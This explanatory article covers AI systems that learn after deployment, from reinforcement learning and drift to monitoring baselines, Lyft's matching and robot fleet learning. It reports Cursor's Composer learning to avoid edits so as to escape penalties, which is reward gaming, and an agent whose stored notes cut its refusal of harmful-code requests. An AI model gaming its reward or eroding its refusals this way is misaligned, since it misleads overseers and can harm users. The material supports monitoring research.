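# Monitoring AI systems that keep learning after deployment: robots, digital twins and software that learns from its users

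## What does it mean for an AI system to learn in deployment?

Learning in deployment means changing an AI system's behaviour by training it on feedback from its real use. Most AI systems do not learn this way. A developer trains a model on a large body of data, tests it, freezes its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) and releases it. The model may then answer millions of people without any of those conversations changing it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its parameters.

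Some AI systems keep learning after deployment. The company behind one code editor retrains its assistant several times a day on how programmers react to it. A ride-hailing firm's software adjusts how it matches drivers to riders as the results of earlier matches come in. Fleets of robots learn from their pooled successes and failures. This learning can make a system much better suited to the place where it works. But it also gradually makes the system different from the one engineers tested, and so harder to monitor than a system that doesn't change.

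### Policy, reward and value

Much learning in deployment is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, a warehouse robot might pick up boxes and set them on a conveyor belt. Its cameras and force sensors provide an observation, such as a stack of two boxes within reach, and its policy turns that observation into an action. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function π(s, a), the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. In a modern robot, a neural network usually computes these probabilities, so changing the network's parameters changes what the robot does.

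After each action, the system receives a reward, which is a single number. Suppose the engineers award +1 for a box on the belt, −5 for a dropped box and 0 for everything else. The reward is the only feedback the learning process gets, so a box that reaches the belt crushed still earns +1.

Reward covers only the present step. The value of a choice is the total reward that can be expected to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward one step away counts at 90% and a reward two steps away at 81%. Now suppose the robot pulls out the lower of the two boxes first. It earns +1 at once, but half the time the upper box then falls, and only half the time does it reach the belt:

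1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5)) = −0.8

Reaching for the upper box first costs a step that earns nothing, after which both boxes arrive safely:

0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71

A robot trained only to get the next reward would pull from the bottom of the stack.

Nobody hands the robot these values, so the learning process has to estimate them from what happens. A simple rule moves the old estimate part of the way towards each new result:

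new estimate = old estimate + step size × (result − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for lifting a glossy box by suction is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the robot drops the box, for a reward of −5. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (−5 − 0.5) = −0.05. This single drop has made the estimate negative, so the policy shifts away from using suction on glossy boxes. The process then repeats with the next box. The robot improves its estimates only for actions it takes, so it must sometimes try a grip whose result is uncertain. This is called exploration, and in a working warehouse it can lead to dropped boxes.

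Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), who argue in *Position* for letting deployed systems keep learning, also use the step size to distinguish systems that stop learning from those that continue. If engineers shrink the step size to zero, the system settles permanently on one policy, but if it never reaches zero, the system keeps adjusting for as long as rewards arrive.

### How often the system changes

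When a system is frozen, people use the same model that the testers examined, so the test results remain findings about the model in use, however long it runs.

Most providers of large language models retrain them every few months. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. Each version stays frozen until the next swap, so people use the same model that testers examined. Behdin and colleagues draw the performance of such a system as a sawtooth that falls as the world changes and jumps back up at each retraining.

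*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, in about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights (the parameters of its neural network). The new checkpoint then goes through automated tests for regressions and goes live if the results are good. The checkpoint in use is the one that was tested, but it is replaced within hours, and the tests have to fit inside the cycle. At that pace, a full year of updates would produce about 1,750 checkpoints.

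Speed matters because the training method works best on data that the current model generated, and each update makes the earlier data stale. For its older code-completion model, Cursor cut the time needed to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next step to between 1.5 and 2 hours.

Some systems go furthest and update as each result comes in. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system that, according to Behdin and colleagues, revises its value estimates from live outcomes. Before the global rollout, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the real market and compare the results. These experiments tested the learning rule and the policies it produced during the trial. The rule has kept changing the policy since then, so nobody has tested the exact policy a rider encounters on a given evening. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting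 an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same situation as a sequence: evaluators test a model, M, and users encounter its later versions, M′, M″ and so on. According to the essay, learning of this kind at scale was still fairly far off for the most capable models in January 2026. Some people are working hard to bring it closer. For example, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

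### Parameters, memory and surrounding software

People often say that a system "learned" something when its parameters have not changed. A chatbot that recalls a user's name, for example, has usually looked it up in a separate database. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, divides an agent into its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its accumulated memory and its neural parameters. It describes methods that improve the prompt or the memory without changing the parameters. Ordinary software surrounds all three parts, including the tools the system can call, speed limits and routing rules.

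Suppose the warehouse robot starts to avoid aisle 7. The cause may be a stored note that the floor there is wet. An operator can read the note, see that it is out of date and delete it. If the cause is instead a technician's edit to the route map, the version history shows the edit and one command reverses it.

The remaining possibility is that the robot slipped in aisle 7 three times and training changed its parameters. There is then no entry to read, because the lesson consists of small changes to a great many numbers that also help determine how the robot takes corners and grips boxes. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, makes the general point that an update does more than add a fact, because it disturbs internal features that already encode earlier behaviour. This is why parameter changes are the hardest to inspect.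 They are also the hardest to undo, since engineers have no reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a network without affecting the rest. They can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, but this removes the lesson about aisle 7 along with everything else the robot has learned since, perhaps including how to lift a new kind of crate.

Some designs fall in between. Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, adds a small set of weights to a frozen base model and trains only those. Engineers can remove the added weights all at once, but they are no easier to interpret than any other weights.

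Memory can still make a system less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large openly available model, work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its past attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its parameters had not changed. One advantage of this kind of learning is that deleting the notes would restore the original agent, but someone first has to suspect that the notes are the problem. "Frozen" therefore describes only a system's parameters, and its behavior can still change considerably as its memory grows.

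### Drift

Drift is a change over time, and one thing that can change is a system's inputs. Input drift is a change in how often different observations occur, written as a change in P(X) in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), where X is what the system observes. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied a case at the engineering company Bosch, where software that predicts maintenance needs had to handle 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration brought unfamiliar sensor data while older ones stayed in production. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives.

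The right answers can change while the inputs look the same. This change in P(Y | X) is known as concept drift. For example, when the rubber pads on the warehouse robot's gripper wear smooth, a box that looks exactly as it did last month needs a firmer squeeze. A monitor can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any right answers, although the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cautions that such a change may not affect performance. To confirm that the right answers have changed, someone has to find out what they are now.

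Finally, the system's *own behaviour* can drift when an update changes its policy, so that the same observation leads to a different action. For example, part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Over successive updates it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. If both parameters and memory stay fixed, learning cannot cause this form of drift.

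For physical machines, engineers may also have a digital twin, a computer model of one particular system that they keep up to date with data from that system and use to inform decisions about it. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) treats the two-way link as central to the idea, with data going from the machine to the model and predictions coming back to guide the machine.

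### Two loops side by side

A system that learns in deployment runs in a learning loop in which it acts, collects feedback, updates and is redeployed. A careful operator also runs a monitoring loop of measuring, comparing, raising alarms and responding. The response is often the weakest step. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says practitioners at workshops reported that it can be unclear what the plan is once an anomaly is found.

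The two loops can also join, so that an alarm triggers another update. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes how engineers use drift detectors to build adaptive models. When the detector fires, the model resets or retrains part of itself.

The comparison step needs a baseline. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a method for forecasting the load on cloud computers, shows the usual way to set one. Before deployment, its designers run the model on data held back from training and record its average error. In use, a monitor averages the most recent errors and raises an alarm when that average exceeds the recorded one by a set factor. The warehouse robot dropped 2% of boxes in its acceptance test, so if the operator sets the factor at 1.5, the alarm sounds above 3%, which means 16 or more drops in a window of 500 picks. This design is sensible for a frozen robot because the 2% was measured on the same policy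 that is now running. A sustained rise therefore points to something outside the policy, such as worn pads or new packaging.

Once the robot starts learning, the 2% describes a policy it no longer uses. If updates bring drops down to 1% and a bad update then doubles them, the rate is back at 2% and the alarm doesn't go off. The robot might also learn to lift awkward boxes that it used to leave for people, and drop 3.5% of a much harder mix. The alarm would then go off, even though the robot may be doing what its owner hoped.

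If the reference is remeasured after every update, a gradual rise in drops can go unnoticed. If each update makes drops 10% more frequent than the one before, no single comparison comes near the factor of 1.5, but ten updates raise the rate from 2% to about 5.2% (2% × 1.1¹⁰). With an update every five hours, that takes about two days. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a system that monitors a medical prediction model across several sites. It updates its reference only when the statistical test finds no drift, to avoid contaminating the reference with drifted data. This guards against sudden changes better than slow ones, since a change too small for the test to detect can still enter the reference.

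An absolute limit, such as a rule that the robot must never drop more than 3% of standard boxes, means the same thing however many times the policy is updated. But someone has to know the right number in advance, and for much of what a learning system does, nobody knows it. For example, there is no correct rate at which a coding assistant should edit code rather than ask a question. Composer's edit rate might have fallen because the model had become properly careful with vague requests, which Cursor wanted, or because asking questions avoided penalties. Cursor's engineers could not tell which from the rate alone.

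## Why not freeze the system instead?

Freezing the robot would keep its 2% baseline valid, but the robot would no longer adapt as the warehouse changes. People disagree about how serious this drawback is and whether learning in deployment is the best way to avoid it.

### Four sources of change

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed system should keep learning because the world it works in always changes after training.

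A system's own actions change its surroundings. If a recommender keeps suggesting one kind of video, its users' tastes shift, and what it learned about them before release becomes outdated. Seasons and markets change independently of the system, and hardware ages. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement all day loses accuracy as its joints wear.

People also change their minds about what they want. After a run of complaints, the warehouse's owner might decide that a crushed box counts as a failure, even though the robot still gets a reward of +1 for it. The system will also meet situations that are new to it. Behdin and colleagues draw on the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is always richer than any system inside it can represent, so no finite training phase could cover everything.

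Learning does not handle all four equally well. It works well for wear, because the robot gets thousands of chances to adjust its grip. When goals change, somebody has to rewrite the reward before learning can help. Learning helps least with a rare disaster, because the robot has nothing to learn from until the disaster has happened.

The argument also requires what Behdin and colleagues call measurable deployment, meaning that a trustworthy reward signal is still available after release. Instruments in a factory test hall can score a robot vacuum cleaner's work, but feedback in a home is sporadic. Behdin and colleagues also exempt problems that a fixed policy can fully solve. Checkers is an example, because researchers have proved how to play it perfectly and further learning can't improve on perfect play.

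### Lyft's driver matching

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's matching system. Every few seconds, the software gathers the waiting riders and available drivers, scores each possible pairing, and picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. The new system scores a pairing by its effect on the driver's earnings over the following hours, which depend partly on where the trip ends.

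To do this, the system estimates the value of being an available driver at each place and time. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the value of starting there and then is the average, $225. Suppose a rider there wants a $45 trip to San Francisco, where an available driver can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the trip is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than an average start. A $45 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver could expect to earn only another $150, is worth $30 less than an average start.

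The same difference drives the learning, in a version of the warehouse robot's update rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the driver's present situation, s′ the situation at the destination, r the fare, d the length of the trip, γ the discount and α the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the San Francisco trip raises the Oakland estimate from $225 to $227. When a driver sits idle, the reward is zero and the estimate falls slightly every four seconds. The system learns from fares, driver positions and the outcomes of its own matches. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, its estimates rose above the previous week's, and they came back down within days.

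Lyft could not test this by giving half its riders the new system, because both halves would share drivers, and better-placed drivers would help both. It therefore ran switchback experiments on whole regions at a time. In a simplified version of the design, one algorithm is chosen at random for a given hour, the other runs the next hour, and the order is reversed the following week. The engineers discarded the data around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle, so the actual periods had to be longer than four hours, and the experiment ran for a month.

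The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

These are strong results from a real market, but they do not isolate the benefit of continual learning. The control hours used Lyft's regular algorithm, as Sébastien Martin, who co-wrote the paper, explained in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023). Unlike that algorithm, the new system kept learning, and it also looked further ahead. Separating the two effects would require a third group of hours in which the new system ran with its learned values frozen.

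Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a matching system that also looks ahead using learned driver values. Engineers retrain those values weekly, partly because stability matters so much when decisions move real people around. In switchback experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber and Lyft started from different baselines, so the gap between 2.2% and Lyft's 3% doesn't measure the value of learning in real time. But Uber's result shows that looking ahead helps even when the values stay fixed for a week. Uber is now exploring real-time learning too, presumably because its engineers expect further gains.

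### What freezing offers, and how frozen models decay

A fixed policy makes thorough testing practical. If an acceptance test takes a week, engineers can run it on a robot that will then stay unchanged for a year, but they can't repeat it after every update to a robot that updates nightly. An inspector can also certify a particular version, which helps explain why regulators tend to prefer fixed policies. After an accident, engineers can feed the same sensor readings to the same policy and watch it make the same choice.

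A fixed policy is also easier for other teams to work with. Martin told Kellogg Insight that a pricing team running an experiment wants everything else to stay the same, because a matching algorithm that keeps changing makes the results hard to interpret. With reinforcement learning, he said, "you give away a lot of control".

However, there is evidence that frozen models get worse. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of prediction model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They compared each model's error at training time with its error on later data, and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They had chosen datasets with no abrupt changes, so sudden shocks do not explain the result.

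That figure is now several years old and comes from small forecasting models. It measures how often quality fell, but not by how much. The differences between the models may be more useful. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. Choosing a more stable model can therefore prevent some decay without any learning in deployment. But a frozen system needs monitoring too, because its performance can decline suddenly after a long good period.

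*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts clicks for an advertising system handling roughly a hundred thousand requests a second. With its weights fixed, the model's advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, so the engineers fine-tune it daily.

### Retraining on a schedule

Regular retraining, such as daily fine-tuning, is a middle course. Behdin and colleagues accept that this counts as a way of learning, but object that people, not the system, decide when and how it happens. How much does that reduce performance?

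In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared the options in 3,933 runs on three data streams, one artificial and two built from real records. The right answers changed partway through each stream. Some models never changed after training, some could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times on a fixed schedule, and some updated after every example. The table gives their average accuracy after the change. Its last column divides the scheduled models' gain over the frozen models by the gain from constant updating.

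| Data | Frozen | Scheduled retraining | Update after every example | Share of the gain captured by the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% | 57% |
| Network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 83% |
| Loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 95% |

Retraining on a schedule recovered more than half of the benefit in each case, and nearly all of it for loans. It did worst when the artificial data flipped between two patterns every 1,000 examples, reaching 56.0% against 52.5% for the frozen model. Slow releases also reduce the benefit. If each retraining takes 520 steps to prepare and the schedule calls for one every 500, every second retraining is skipped, so only ten of the twenty planned take place.

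Dasari's set-up favors constant updating because it used simple linear models and supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction. A real lender may wait months or years to find out whether a borrower defaults, so it can't learn from each loan right away.

Frequent retraining can be wasteful when conditions are fairly stable. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten sales-forecasting models on two large retail datasets. For nearly all of them, a year without retraining made the forecasts less than 5% worse, and retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both datasets, so the result gives little reason to retrain less often where customers or products change quickly.

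Retraining takes staff time and new data as well as computing, and any new release carries risk. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100,000 picks a month and drops 2% of boxes when freshly trained, with the rate rising by 0.1 percentage points each month. Without retraining, it drops 30,600 boxes in a year, an average of 2.55%. Retraining every three months reduces that to 25,200, or 2.1%. The three retrainings therefore prevent 5,400 drops. At $5 a drop, that saves $27,000, so retraining pays for itself only if each round, including testing, costs less than $9,000.

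Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive a general limit on the number of retrainings that can be worthwhile:

r* ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of periods, L is the most the error rate can change if training happens one period later, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For the robot, T is 12, L is 0.001 and a month of nothing but drops would cost $500,000. If a retraining costs $72,000, α is 0.144 and the limit is 12 − √144 = 0, so the owner should not retrain that year. The limit is mainly useful for ruling retraining out, because it is loose and still permits up to seven retrainings when each costs $9,000.

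Some systems combine the approaches. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a recommender that makes small local adjustments between hourly updates. Each hourly update loads a full set of parameters from the central training cluster, which keeps drift from accumulating. A complete retraining can follow after days or weeks.

### Is a frozen system safer?

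Behdin and colleagues defend continued learning on grounds of safety as well as performance. They write that "fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative", because such policies either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and both carry risks. They are right about freezing, but it does not follow that learning is less risky. Showing that would require measuring the harm done by both frozen and learning systems.

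One experiment used a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. It compared a policy that keeps learning with checkpoints of that policy, saved every 30,000 steps and run without updates. The learning policy kept the rod upright, while the frozen checkpoints increasingly lacked the force to overcome the rust. Without rust, the frozen policy did just as well once training had converged. However, the score covers only how upright and steady the rod is and how much force the policy uses, and the simulation contains nothing that a bad action could damage.

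Performance and safety can easily diverge. A stale ride-matching system makes riders wait longer, which is only a nuisance, but a learning system can keep its reward high while doing something dangerous that the reward leaves out. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured the two separately. They gave simulated robots a reward for moving and a cost for breaking a speed limit, while the robots' legs broke and were repaired. Existing methods generally failed to stay within the safety limits while also remembering earlier skills.

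Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, found that a simulated car merging onto a highway committed fewer safety violations when its safety limits adapted to conditions than when they stayed fixed. This is a reason to worry about freezing the safety limits, but the experiment did not compare a learning policy with a frozen one.

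A fair comparison would test a frozen policy, a regularly retrained one and a continual learner under the same changing conditions, with equally good safeguards and monitoring. It would measure harm separately from reward, including any harm done while exploring, and record how often people had to step in. It would need to run long enough to include some bad updates.

Whether continual learning reduces drops depends on the alternative. If the learning robot holds its drop rate at 2%, plus 0.2 percentage points for exploration, it drops 26,400 boxes in the year. That is fewer than the frozen robot's 30,600 but more than the 25,200 dropped by the robot retrained every three months. One bad update that raises the drop rate by 10 percentage points would erase the learning robot's 4,200-box advantage over the frozen robot after 42,000 picks, or just under two weeks. Whether learning is better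 than freezing therefore depends largely on how often bad updates get through and how quickly somebody notices them.

Dropped boxes are common enough to count, but collisions with people can be much rarer. If a robot strikes a person once in a million picks under one policy and twice in a million under another, it would take about 20 robot-years of work under each policy to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

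## How do robots learn while they work?

A fleet gathers experience much faster than a single robot. Measuring how often one policy hits people takes roughly 20 robot-years of work, which a hundred warehouse robots would complete in about ten weeks. But the company running them may also want to train the policy on that work, and then the policy changes many times before the measurement is finished.

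In fleet learning, robots attempt tasks and upload recordings, a central computer trains one shared policy on all of them, and the robots download the new version. In 2026, research teams ran this cycle on fleets of 16 and 96 robots, and the robots became much better at their tasks within hours. However, the published results come from test settings, and the teams measured task success but not harm.

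### Earlier systems

Most robot policies start with imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements. When the robot works on its own, small errors build up. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far left, the robot faces a scene that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is likely to be worse.

Human interventions help because they show the robot how to recover from the problems it actually runs into. In HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the robot learns to imitate the correction. HIL-SERL combines demonstrations and interventions with reinforcement learning. These methods train one robot on one task at a time, as Pan, Feng and colleagues note in *SOP* (2026).

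*π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECAP, a method that learns in batches. Robots attempt a task, people label the outcomes, and a network separate from the robot's policy learns to predict how far the robot is from success. Software then marks whether each action turned out better than predicted, and the policy trains with that mark as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the "better" mark, so it produces the better kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

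Pan and Feng's team built SOP, a system that shortens the wait between a robot's attempt and the update that uses it. The robots upload each attempt as it ends and usually fetch new parameters within seconds or tens of seconds. They switch policies only between attempts, so each recording comes from a single version of the policy.

### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a new learning method to SOP. They trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box, and each took three to five minutes.

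Engineers started with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "Make Tea", into movements. They trained it to imitate 337 hours of human demonstrations, then saved a fixed copy called the reference policy.

The system then trained offline, learning from stored recordings while no robot moved. The team added 128 hours of attempts by older policies to the demonstrations, along with 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the combined recordings showed failures. Imitation can't use these, but reinforcement learning can, because they show which actions don't work.

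The 16 robots then started work, four on groceries and three on each long task. Each robot chose about one second of movement at a time and uploaded the whole recording when the attempt ended. An operator could take over whenever an attempt seemed to need correcting. Meanwhile, a central learner trained on a mixture of roughly half old and half new recordings and sent the latest policy to all the robots every 50 training steps. In one eight-hour run, a recording typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

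During this stage the learner changes only the part of the policy that generates movements. The part that interprets images and language stays frozen, which protects what it learned before.

### Estimating value from success or failure

A robot gets a reward of 1 if its attempt at a task succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it spends four minutes making tea, it gets one number for about 240 decisions, and the learning algorithm has to work out which decisions helped.

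To do this, it estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward it expects after action a in situation s. The discount is 0.9999 per control step, with 30 steps a second, so a certain success four minutes away is worth about 0.49 now. After each second of recorded movement, the estimate shifts towards a target:

target = r + γ³⁰ × V(s′)

This is the same kind of rule as in Lyft's matching system, but here r is the reward earned during that second and s′ is the situation the robot has reached. High values spread backwards through the task, first to the moment before serving the tea, then to the moment before that.

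V(s′) is hard to choose because the recordings contain both skilful and clumsy actions from similar situations. If V(s′) were an average, past clumsy actions would lower the value of a promising situation, while the highest estimate might be a fluke. The learner therefore predicts the distribution of Q values among the recorded actions, divided into 201 bins, and uses a quantile of it as V(s′). If the quantile is 0.9, V(s′) is the lowest value with at least 90% of the distribution at or below it.

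The learner uses a lower quantile when it is less certain:

τ = 0.9 − 0.3 × U

τ is the quantile, and U measures uncertainty. U is 0 when the whole prediction falls into one bin and 1 when it spreads evenly over all 201. (These are the settings for learning on the robots. Offline training starts from a more cautious 0.6.)

Suppose the warehouse robot is holding a glossy box. If every predicted value falls into a single bin near 0.7, then U is 0, τ is 0.9 and V(s′) is 0.7. If the values spread evenly over ten bins near 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, then U is log 10 / log 201 = 0.43. This lowers τ to 0.77, so V(s′) is 0.8 instead of the 0.9 it would be if τ had stayed at 0.9. The lower estimate is still optimistic, since the average of the ten values is 0.55.

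Both choices seem to help. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted spread with a single optimistic estimate, the score on long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. In offline training, adjusting τ for uncertainty averaged 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a fixed τ, although the fixed τ did slightly better on shoe packing.

This caution concerns only whether the task will succeed. The learner's value estimate can be high and quite certain even if the robot brushes against a worker on the way to the belt.

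### Staying near a reference policy

If the policy simply chose the action with the highest Q, it would often pick actions whose value the learner had overestimated. Training therefore aims for a compromise:

new policy(a | s) ∝ reference policy(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and a larger λ keeps the new policy closer to the reference. Suppose the reference policy lifts glossy boxes by suction half the time and by pinching the other half, and the Q values are 0.4 for suction and 0.9 for pinching. With λ at 2, the setting Wang and colleagues report, pinching rises from 50% to 56%. With λ at 0.5, it would rise to 73%. A six-point shift is small, but the robot makes a new choice every second, so such shifts can add up over a long task.

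This is hard in practice because the policy generates each movement by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps, and tracing every parameter's effect through all those steps is slow and unstable. A technique called adjoint matching avoids this by giving each refinement step its own target, based on how Q changes when the movement changes slightly.

The reference policy stays fixed through any number of updates. An action that it would never take has zero probability in the formula, however high its Q. But the network only approximates the formula, and the reference policy is only as safe as the demonstrations it was trained on. Small changes in movement can also bring the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where staying close to the reference policy offers little protection.

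### Results, and the missing test

Each online experiment lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. Wang and colleagues compared their method with imitation alone, HG-DAgger and RECAP. RECAP learned from two batches of about 60 robot-hours.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
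| Learning While Deploying, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Learning While Deploying, after learning on the robots | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The final policy averaged 0.95 over all eight tasks. It also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster than the imitation policy.

The two columns measure different things. A grocery attempt either succeeds or fails, but trained raters score a long task step by step: 1 for a clean step, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure. A robot that performs seven of eight steps perfectly but never serves the tea scores 0.875, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the robot served the tea in 91% of attempts. Wang and colleagues say the raters applied the same rubric to every method, but they don't say whether the raters knew which policy they were watching.

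The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is large for a single afternoon's worth of practice. But like Lyft's trial, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of updating the policy *during* the work. To do that, the team would have had to collect the same 60 robot-hours with the offline policy held fixed, then train on them once. RECAP comes closest to that comparison, but it also learns differently.

The published algorithm does not test a new policy before releasing it. Every 50 training steps, it sends the latest policy to every robot without trying it on a smaller group first. The appendices describe how the system ensures that recordings arrive complete and new parameters reach the robots, but they describe no check on how a new policy behaves. The raters scored the final policy, while the robots spent the four hours running a series of earlier ones.

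### What an intervention teaches

HG-DAgger imitates the person's corrections, and RECAP marks them all as better than predicted, so both rely on the person being good at the task. Learning While Deploying stores human actions in the same way as the robot's own and gives them the reward for the whole attempt, so a correction gets no reward if the attempt fails.

Suppose the warehouse robot tips a box off the stack, an operator takes control and saves it, and the box reaches the belt. The attempt earns a reward of 1, as if the robot had needed no help. The learner may then assign a high value to the moment just before the rescue, even though the box would have fallen without the operator. Penalizing each intervention would reduce this effect. Wang and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect.

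People also vary in skill. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) asked six operators to pack a phone and its accessories into a box by steering a robot remotely. The best two each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, and the worst in 5 of 20.

On a stool-assembly task, learning from interventions on just one robot cut the success rate from 63% to under 2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With eight robots, the same method reached 80%.

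### Learning from the fleet's own successes

Interventions also need skilled people, and larger fleets need more of them. Yu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations and interventions only to prepare a policy for each task. After that, the robots learned from their own attempts, an approach the team calls Collective Experience Learning. Operators still labelled each attempt as a success or failure but no longer showed the robots what to do.

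The policy imitates only successful attempts. Failures determine which parts of those successes it practises most. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar passages, comparing both the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It then raises the priority of those passages:

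new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap

The overlap is the share of a one-second stretch of movement that lies inside a matching passage. The chance of practising a stretch is proportional to its priority.

Suppose warehouse robots keep dropping glossy boxes while turning. A successful turn by another robot starts with a priority of 0.5. Each new failure multiplies that priority by 0.88, then adds 1 if the turn fully matches the failure. After two full matches, the priority is 0.88 × (0.88 × 0.5 + 1) + 1 = 2.27. The priority of a successful lift that also starts at 0.5 but matches neither failure falls to 0.39, so the policy practises the turn nearly six times as often as the lift.

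On phone packing with 16 robots, this targeting raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, whereas practising all of its own successes equally lowered it to 64.2%.

The team tested each final policy 120 times on two robots of the same model that had not contributed any training data. The table compares the largest and smallest fleets for each task.

| Task | Success before fleet learning | Largest fleet | Smallest fleet |
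|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 99.2% (16 robots) | 96.7% (4 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 98.3% (16 robots) | 83.3% (4 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 97.5% (16 robots) | 40.0% (2 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 93.3% (32 robots) | 75.0% (8 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% (96 robots) | 50.8% (4 robots) |

The largest fleets reached success rates of 93.3% to 99.2%, but on every task the smallest fleet finished with a lower success rate than it started with. The drops on the flower and clothes tasks could be due to chance, but those on the two phone tasks are too large for that. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may collect too few successes to match the variety of its failures. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more practice in total. The results don't show how much of their advantage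 came from this extra practice and how much from having more robots.

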